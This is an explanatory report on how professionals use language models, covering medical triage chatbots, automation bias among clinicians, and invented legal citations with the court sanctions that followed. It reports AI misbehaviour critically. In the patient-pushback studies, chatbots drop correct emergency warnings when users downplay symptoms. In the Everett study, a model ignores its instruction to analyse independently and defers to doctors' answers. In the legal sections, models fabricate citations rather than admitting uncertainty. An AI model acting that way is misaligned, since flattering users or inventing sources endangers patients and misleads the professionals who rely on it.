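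The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, with a plausible range from 1.8% to 15.9%. In all 23, they recommended an assessment within 24–48 hours instead of immediately. They often recognised that the patient was deteriorating badly, but justified waiting on the grounds that the patient had no active suicidal intent or was not currently violent. Measured against the judgement of 50 clinicians instead of the researchers' own labels, the under-triage rate was 8.1%.

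The other 763 of the 786 wrong answers were too urgent. The chatbots recommended an immediate assessment for almost half of the patients who could have waited 24–48 hours. They did worst on patients who needed an assessment within a week, getting only 20% of them right. Some of these cases were debatable, since two clinicians chose the same urgency level for a vignette only 63% of the time on average.

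The chatbots mostly agreed on which cases were more urgent. They differed mainly in where they drew the line between urgency levels, and those that missed fewer emergencies tended to rate more of the other cases as more urgent than they were. They were better at ranking cases by urgency than at choosing where to draw those lines. The researchers devised a simple correction for each chatbot, such as treating its "urgent" as "within a week". The corrections improved accuracy without increasing the number of missed emergencies, but the researchers tested them only on reworded versions of the same cases.

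The chatbots also rated their confidence, which was high in 95.6% of all ratings and in all 23 missed emergencies. A clinic that sent only the less confident answers to a nurse for checking would have caught none of them.

The results were similar when the chatbots gave a one-sentence recommendation in their own words, and they recognised 96% of emergencies. This suggests the letter format mattered less here than for asthma. Newer models were not consistently better at spotting emergencies. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant, but Microsoft's own chatbots were not among the 15.

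### Patients who argue

In all these tests, the patient described the problem once and didn't argue, but real patients often have a theory about what is wrong. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) had a model play patients in 1,273 cases from American medical exam questions. In one version, the patient described everything neutrally. In the other, the patient believed a plausible but wrong answer and kept emphasising whatever seemed to support it, while still reporting the evidence against it. After three rounds of conversation, the model under test chose from four possible answers.

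| Model | Neutral patient | Patient with a wrong theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |

When the patient had a wrong theory, accuracy fell by 7 to 39 percentage points across the six models tested, and it generally fell further in weaker models. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than random guessing in these cases. All six models are now old, so current ones may be swayed less by such theories.

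Telling the models to watch for bias, or to separate the patient's opinions from the facts, helped only a little. Accuracy rose by 10 to 39 points for most of the models when a second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, read the transcript and gave the final answer. The researchers attribute the gain to separating the conversation with the patient from the diagnosis. But o1-mini was a reasoning model, so it might have been better at the questions anyway. This resembles the earlier suggestion to paste a model's answer into a new chat for checking, except that here the second model still saw everything the patient had said.

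Patients may also try to convince a chatbot that they aren't having an emergency, because they are frightened or can't afford treatment or a day off work. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) simulated such patients in conversations with three WhatsApp health services in India, Kenya and South Africa. The researchers ran the services on versions of ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, an open medical model from Google.

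The chatbots recognised emergencies at first, but sometimes backed down when the user played down the symptoms without adding medical information. A woman who was 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, which needs immediate attention. When she suggested that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot agreed that this "can be normal". Another chatbot agreed that a mother could wait until morning to take her child to a clinic, although the child had an ear infection and had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light.

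These examples show that a chatbot can drop a correct warning under pressure, but not how often this happens. The lead researchers work for UserTrace, the company behind the simulation method, so they have an interest in finding problems it can detect. A misleading comment in a single message had little effect on ChatGPT Health in clear cases. Repeated pushback may be a bigger risk, which single-message tests can't detect.

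### What people leave out

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with real people. Between August and October 2024, they asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

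The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them the full scenarios, but mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of conversations when participants described the scenarios themselves. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants who used a model included a relevant condition in their final answer.

Useful information was therefore lost both when participants described their symptoms and when they interpreted the model's replies. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms emerged later in only seven of those 16. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were right, and participants were not much better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

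Participants who used their normal sources had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with chatbot users. The groups chose the right level of care about equally often, around 43% of the time overall, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the condition was. Even a good description didn't guarantee good advice. Two people described a bleed in the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

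The three models are old, and the participants were not ill. A real patient knows more about the pain than a written scenario can convey, but may be too frightened to describe it well. Better models won't necessarily solve the problem, because these three could already name a relevant condition in nearly every case.

The study is also a reason for caution about simulated patients like those of Zuo and Mittal. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a model, the model named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. The simulated patients also had trouble with different scenarios than people did.

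Chatbots can ask for missing information, as a good doctor does. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one version, users decided what to say, while the other four interviewed them about their symptoms before suggesting a diagnosis. The researchers checked the suggestions against diagnoses that some users had received from a healthcare provider.

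The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. Accuracy did not differ significantly whether the chatbot used the standard questions that medical students learn or chose its own. Its suggestions were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, though the clinicians could not ask their own questions. But the study measured whether the right diagnosis was among five suggestions, so it doesn't show how well the chatbot recognised emergencies.

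Unless instructed to, models don't reliably ask patients enough questions. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches, in which leading models did not become more cautious when patients gave them less information. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which included newer models such as GPT-5.5, even weak models reliably recognised obvious emergencies. But the same model often questioned one patient thoroughly and then advised the next before asking enough questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was strong in other respects, passed only 36% of the triage tests, compared with 60% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

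A chatbot may not ask about the symptom that matters, whether the patient writes to it directly or a nurse pastes in the patient's message. The nurse can at least ask the standard questions first and include the answers. If a patient arrives reassured by a chatbot, it's worth finding out what the patient told it and whether it gave a more urgent warning earlier in the conversation.

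## Do professionals catch a model's errors when they check its output?

Professionals can review a model's output and still accept its mistakes. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Yet most rules on professional use of AI rely on a qualified reviewer to notice mistakes. Sometimes nobody reviews the output at all, as when lawyers filed citations that a chatbot had invented.

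van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the professional follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. A doctor might prescribe a drug that the model recommended, although the notes record an allergy to it. In an error of omission, the professional fails to act because the machine didn't prompt it, for example by not ordering a scan that the model never mentioned.

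Omissions are probably harder to catch, because the reviewer has no wrong statement to notice. They also made up more than 80% of the models' severe errors in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026), which tested language models on questions that general doctors had sent to specialists.

### When the suggestion is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The experiment used no language model or other working AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46%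 among the most experienced.

The suggestions were simulated, they were wrong far more often than those of real systems, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. So the experiment shows that even experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic. Sánchez cites another experiment in which wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine.

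In a smaller study of AI omissions, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cases the AI had missed, the typical reader detected 71% when working alone and 39% when using the AI.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested how physicians used a language model's advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

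| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the errors affected only the other three, reasoning scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on physicians who read the advice may have been larger. But no group worked without the model, so the trial can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none.

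In the simulation study *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 trainee radiologists written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report included an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage, with a short interpretation. About half of the estimates each trainee saw were deliberately wrong, typically by about 41 percentage points.

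| Correct decisions on what to do next | AI estimate right | AI estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

When the AI underestimated a cancer's risk, the early-stage trainees made the right decision in only 12 of 25 answers, compared with 23 of 25 when its estimate was right. They were somewhat less confident in the wrong estimates, typically rating their confidence at 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones. Advanced trainees rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 1.

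The advanced trainees resisted when very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment often didn't, perhaps because the trainees' task was easier to check. The trainees read a description of the findings, so anyone who knew what the words implied could see that the percentage didn't fit. The radiologists had to interpret the images themselves. However, there were only ten advanced trainees, and an estimate wrong by 10 points would have been harder to spot than one wrong by 41.

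### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A professional who can't judge a model's answer can still decline to rely on it and order a test, ask a colleague or refer the client elsewhere. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still decline when an AI's answer is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six difficult questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their model nearly always got wrong.

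In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. The second study added a confidence rating. Half its participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining.

| | Declined to answer | Average confidence | Correct |
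|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 29.6 | 28% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 75.9 | 10% |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 37.7 | 33% |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 73.5 | 17% |

With AI available and no money at stake, people were correct about a third as often as people without AI, but more than twice as confident. Putting money at stake made them consult the AI slightly less, 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4, and they got more answers right. It didn't significantly change how often they declined to answer. When the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with AI available declined 8% of questions, up from 2%, but people without AI declined 41%. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

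Trusting the advice may have been reasonable, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain the result because the advice was usually wrong. The participants didn't know it was usually wrong, and chatbots often answer questions about films correctly. Several newer models answered most of these questions correctly when the researchers tried them.

The participants were also not professionals, and 10 cents is a small stake compared with a patient's health or a licence to practise. A doctor working in their specialty has more knowledge to check an answer against. The result is most worrying for questions at the edge of a professional's competence, where they are most tempted to use a model and "I don't know" is often the right answer. Models also tend to answer when they should decline, as the experiment with penalties of up to 100 points showed, so the person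 and the model may both make this mistake.

### Real errors among mostly good answers

Trials with planted errors exaggerate how often advice is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) instead used the mistakes an assistant made by itself. The assistant, CORA, ran on the open model Llama 4 Scout and searched medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answered. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 exam-style questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations and could change their own.

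Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Readers can also use the study's published counts to work out what happened when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| | Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644 answers) | 73% | 90% |
| CORA wrong (92 answers) | 52% | 34% |

The physicians avoided only about a third of CORA's errors. In nearly half of the cases where CORA was wrong, the physicians had also been wrong before seeing its answer, and none of them then found the correct answer. A reviewer who would have answered wrongly alone is unlikely to catch the model's error. Assistance still helped on average, because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong.

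The citations made a big difference. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer. The next table shows what they did when they had initially disagreed with CORA and either they or CORA was right.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
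| CORA wrong, physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Reading the sources was a useful check when they plainly didn't support CORA's answer, but when they seemed to support it, most physicians gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked supportive, so physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

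People make some of the same mistakes as a model without seeing its output, so agreeing with a wrong suggestion isn't always automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only about half of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't.

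The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance. Doctors with the assistant were also more likely to include the right diagnosis among their three suggestions (74.6% compared with 62.3%). That comparison somewhat overstates the assistant's benefit, because the unassisted doctors couldn't look anything up. At least one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

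The largest test for copying was a randomised trial in two Chinese hospitals, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot interviewed patients before their appointments and sent the specialist a report with possible diagnoses. Consultations were 28.7% shorter. To check for copying, the researchers tested whether a computer could tell the specialists' notes on these patients from their notes on patients who hadn't used the chatbot, and it did little better than guessing.

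This is reassuring evidence that the reports didn't noticeably change how specialists wrote or what they decided, but it is weaker evidence about whether they caught errors. They spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, and a specialist who copied a correct diagnosis would have written much the same note as one who reached it independently. The test also pooled all the notes, so it could easily have missed a few copied mistakes.

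### Ignoring good advice

Professionals can also reject correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but didn't test either explanation.

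Later trials have found more benefit from assistance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a second trial by Goh's group, in which doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with theirs and pointed out disagreements. These doctors scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. The model alone scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

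Wu and colleagues tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4, with 101 American general doctors, who each wrote care plans for six cases. The doctors did better with the model than without it, but still scored below the leading models alone. Many hardly used it, and those who did use it averaged fewer than two rounds of messages. They also left out many of its good suggestions. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than they actually did, and higher than the model's answers.

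The scoring rewarded complete plans and often counted implied steps as missing, which may have penalised doctors who wrote briefly. But the result fits the findings of a trial in Kenyan clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 9,691 patients. A language model reviewed some clinicians' notes during the visit and sent a red alert if it detected a serious problem.

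Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe in 918 cases and as unsafe to some degree in only 42. The clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases and partly in 573. The experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases, most of which must have been failures to act fully on good advice. Clinicians who had the model wrote better notes and treatment plans, but the share of patients whose treatment failed within two weeks didn't differ significantly (2.2% with the model, 2.0% without).

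Radiologists can also underuse AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI ranked chest X-rays better than 78% of them did. Seeing its output didn't improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. Combined with the trials of planted errors, this suggests that professionals have trouble telling which of an AI's answers to trust, rather than simply trusting it too much or too little.

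### What improves the checking?

The physicians in the Pakistani trial had all taken a 20-hour course, which didn't prevent automation bias. The trial can't show whether the course reduced the bias, because that would require an untrained group that received the same wrong advice. All 60 participants in a related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also received training.

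A simple warning may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who were warned later reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of those who weren't.

Experience seems to give partial protection against wrong advice. The two breast-imaging experiments suggest this, and so does the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, which found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. However, Medical Economics reports that highly trained experts have the strongest tendency to override better algorithms. They may therefore reject some bad advice because they resist advice in general. A firm that relies on senior staff to check a model should also record how often they reject answers that turn out to be right.

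Explanations of a model's output are a weak safeguard on their own. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. Another study found that written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though some of the explanations contained errors. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, so they may not show how the system reached its answer.

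Explanations are more useful when the reader can check them. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians rejected a model's reasoning in 50 cases because it was circular or contained invented facts. In 49 of these, they also declined to rank its final answer first. But physicians checking this way would still miss an error with a plausible explanation, as happened with CORA's wrong answers when the citations seemed to support them.

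The most common advice is to **answer before seeing the AI's output**. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people who judged whether defendants were guilty before seeing a wrong AI assessment were more accurate than those who judged after seeing it, even though it was no longer on display. But people who answer first don't always keep a correct answer when the AI disagrees. The dermatology physicians all answered first, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

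In a study by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the model's opinion first scored three percentage points higher overall than those who answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was statistically significant. The model was usually right, so seeing its answer early did more good than harm. Answering first is likely to help most when the model is often wrong.

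Whether the doctor or the model answers first can also affect the model's answer. The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. Everett and colleagues had told the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't. This resembles the sycophancy in earlier experiments, and to avoid it, professionals should again leave their own view out of the prompt.

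Among ways to help professionals catch a model's errors, **a warning light** has the best direct evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a traffic light and a score for each recommendation. The score was the average rating from three language models of different types. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

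That is a useful gain for little effort, though the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The benefit may also be smaller in practice. Other models can probably spot an error inserted by a researcher more easily than one ChatGPT makes by itself, because different models tend to make some of the same mistakes. A green light on a shared mistake could make a physician less careful.

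### Does long use weaken the skill?

Checking a diagnosis takes much the same knowledge as making one. If professionals lose that knowledge because a model makes the diagnoses for them, they will also get worse at checking the model's diagnoses.

Sánchez's search of the medical literature found only one study that measured this directly. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared the colonoscopies these doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

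The doctors may have become less vigilant, but the study had no comparison group, so changes in the patients or the season could also explain some of the fall. Three months is too short to show whether a loss lasts. The AI marked spots on a video, which is very different from discussing a case with a language model.

The evidence on language models themselves is weaker. Van Zyl cites a survey of 666 people in which those who used AI tools more often did worse on critical thinking. Heavy use might have weakened their thinking, or people who found it difficult might have turned to AI more. Van Zyl also describes an experiment in which people who had written essays with a language model then had to write without it. Their essays were worse, and they showed weaker connections between brain regions. An essay-writing experiment can't show what years of use do to a professional, so van Zyl goes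 too far in concluding that such use causes lasting changes in the brain.

Trainees may be at greater risk than experienced staff because they might never acquire a skill. The early-stage radiology trainees were the most easily misled, and they would learn less from each case if they let the model decide. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that automating routine cases leaves people with only the hardest ones and less of the everyday practice that prepares them for those. This is an argument rather than a finding, but it applies equally to a law firm that gives its simple contracts to a model.

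An employer can test for loss of skill by having staff handle a sample of cases without AI and tracking the results over time. Sánchez suggests such audits for clinicians, along with records of how often they override the system. Nobody has yet shown that these measures prevent harm, but without them a firm could not tell whether its reviewers can still do the work they check.

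## What do courts, regulators and professional bodies require of the person who signs?

In most licensed professions, the person who signs a document is answerable for all of it, including any part a language model wrote. The record is fullest in law, because judges publish their reasons and an invented case is easy to expose by looking it up.

### How a model invents a case

American lawyers identify a decision by its parties and its place in a series of printed volumes. For example, "995 F.2d 348" means the decision that starts on page 348 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter, second series. A model learns this format from many thousands of citations, but the format doesn't reveal which numbers belong to which case. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes such facts as arbitrary, because no rule determines them. A model that hasn't retained a particular citation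 often produces one that looks real instead of saying it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this happens because training and testing reward guesses.

An invented case can closely resemble a real one. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, a lawyer cited "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". That case does not exist, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings* does. The judge attached the fake decision to his own as a warning, and the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, briefly imported its text.

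Specialist legal tools try to prevent this with retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a database first and give the model the documents they find. This makes invented cases less likely, but the search can return the wrong document or the model can misread the right one. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law using a standard the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The older case was real, so checking that it existed would not have exposed the error.

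### 2,334 cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about invented material in legal filings. It had 912 entries in late January 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About 60% of the American cases in June involved people representing themselves, and the rest involved lawyers.

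The list measures how often courts catch and report the problem, not how often it happens. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented content. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 briefs written with AI contain an invented case, that judges notice 20 of them, and that they mention 10 in a published decision. The list would grow by 10. If judges noticed 40 and mentioned half of them, the list would grow by 20, even if lawyers had become no more careless. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers write with AI, so the count can't be turned into a rate.

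Even the count varies by source. In early June, Charlotin had counted 1,058 American cases, Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions, and Westlaw on 797.

The quarterly figures have fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had reached 117 by late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools, and doubts that the total is large "all things considered". Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more of the recent decisions. Courts also rule weeks or months after a filing, so the figures lag behind what lawyers are doing now.

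Sobel, Liu and Park (2026), in *A Typology of Typos*, looked for defective citations in millions of American filings from 2015 to 2025. About 6% of citations were defective every year, including the years before ChatGPT, with no recent spike. A wrong page number is therefore weak evidence that a lawyer used a chatbot. But the steady rate doesn't show that invented cases are rare. People make so many citation errors that a small increase caused by AI would be hard to see, and the researchers found it very difficult to tell AI errors from human ones.

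### How often the tools are wrong

Controlled tests measure error rates, though each defines an error differently. Magesh and colleagues asked commercial research tools over 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight versions of ChatGPT to draft 92 legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted only cases that didn't exist or whose name didn't match the reference, so their figures exclude subtler errors. GPT-3.5 invented about 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

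*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight research systems on European data protection law and a national civil code.

| Study | Tool | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues, 2025 | Lexis and Westlaw AI tools | Answer with a false statement or unsupportive source | 17% to 33% |
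| Afane and colleagues, March 2026 | Lexis+ AI | Wrong yes-or-no answer | 36% |
| Afane and colleagues, March 2026 | Westlaw AI | Wrong yes-or-no answer | 42% |
| Liu and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-5.1 | Invented or mismatched citation | 6.6% of citations |
| Das and colleagues, August 2026 | Eight research systems | Answer with at least one unsupported claim | 8% to 48% |

The GPT-5.1 figure looks low only because it is a rate per citation. If each citation in a brief had an independent 6.57% chance of being invented, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contained at least one would be:

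1 − 0.9343²⁰ = 0.74

Invented citations probably cluster in certain documents, so the true share of affected briefs would be lower, but a lawyer would still need to check every citation.

Some of these results are unfair to the tools. Westlaw's survey tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so Afane and colleagues had to cut the background information. The answer key, which government lawyers had spent months compiling, also missed some state laws. Correcting the key raised the measured accuracy of the researchers' own system from 83% to 92%, but they didn't make the same correction for the commercial tools.

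Lawyers also make mistakes without AI. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of 200 research questions, four AI products scored 74% to 78% overall in July 2025, and lawyers working without AI scored 69%. However, companies could withdraw their products before publication, so the published scores may come from the better ones.

Automatic checking is improving, but it can't yet replace reading the case. In Liu and colleagues' test, a GPT-5 system with database access found 84.4% of planted citation errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right, was 55.0%, implying that only about 41% of its warnings were right. About a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong, and in a brief with fewer errors, a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms.

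### *United States v. Farris*

John Farris pleaded guilty to federal crimes in Kentucky and appealed against the part of his sentence that punished him for leading others in drug trafficking. He couldn't afford a lawyer, so the court appointed Steven Howe at public expense. The Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Farris*, dated 3 April 2026, is about Howe and does not decide the appeal.

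The judges first became suspicious because the main brief had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results", and CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI product. They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited. The sources were real, but the briefs misdescribed two of them. Howe said the court in *Washington* had reversed a longer sentence for a leadership role, when it had upheld one. In *Anthony* the court had ruled for the defendant, but on how to count participants, a question that had nothing to do with Farris.

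Ordered to explain, Howe admitted that a member of staff had uploaded documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft. He had then worked on the draft for six hours. He said he was unfamiliar with the program, accepted full responsibility, and noted that nobody had disciplined him in a 40-year career.

The court held that lawyers must verify every citation and proposition they submit, whatever tools they use, including those from trusted legal publishers, and even when the cases exist. Howe also fell short of his duties by leaving staff to supervise the AI's work. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case, referred him for possible discipline and sent the opinion to the Kentucky bar. Farris got a new lawyer but faced a further delay.

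Howe's six hours of editing show that reviewing a draft is different from verifying it. He presumably improved the argument and the style, but he didn't check the quotations against two cases and a sentencing guideline, which might have taken half an hour.

Other courts agree on the duty but not on the penalty. Kegler Brown, a law firm, contrasts *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week and finds that the judges disagreed on how harshly to respond. The Fifth Circuit (2026) took into account that a lawyer who hadn't verified an AI-written brief was also "not forthcoming" when asked about it. Relying on a trusted source can sometimes excuse an error. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a California case on Charlotin's list, the court denied sanctions over a non-existent case that had come from Bloomberg Law, because the lawyer had been neither reckless nor dishonest.

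### Must the other side check?

ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California dispute over custody of a dog in which two fake cases ended up in a court order because nobody checked them. Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited the cases in a letter refusing Joan Pablo Torres Campos shared custody. Torres's lawyer replied without noticing they were fake, and later cited them in a proposed order that the trial judge adopted.

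Torres appealed, and in March 2026 the appeal court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on fake cases. The mistake had started with the other side, but the court held that Torres had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had put the cases in the order without checking them.

That lawyer had submitted the fake cases herself. Courts have been more lenient with lawyers who only failed to spot an opponent's. In a 2025 California case, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the judges fined the lawyer who cited fabricated material $10,000 and refused to award legal fees to the winning side, which hadn't reported it. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it a "slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. The more lenient approach seems about right, since opposing lawyers are well placed to catch a fake but did not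 create it, and their clients pay for the hours spent looking.

### The duties behind the sanctions

Most American states base their conduct rules for lawyers on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). In July 2024 the ABA applied the Model Rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, which UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* summarises. Three of the duties it covers are directly relevant to cases like Howe's.

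- Competence (Rule 1.1) includes keeping up with relevant technology, so a lawyer has to know how a tool can fail before using it.
- Candour (Rule 3.3) forbids false statements to a court. A lawyer who files an invented case and learns of it has to correct the record.
- Supervision (Rules 5.1 and 5.3) makes lawyers responsible for how colleagues and staff use these tools.

The opinion also covers confidentiality, communication with clients and fees. A lawyer who bills by the hour can't charge for hours the tool saved.

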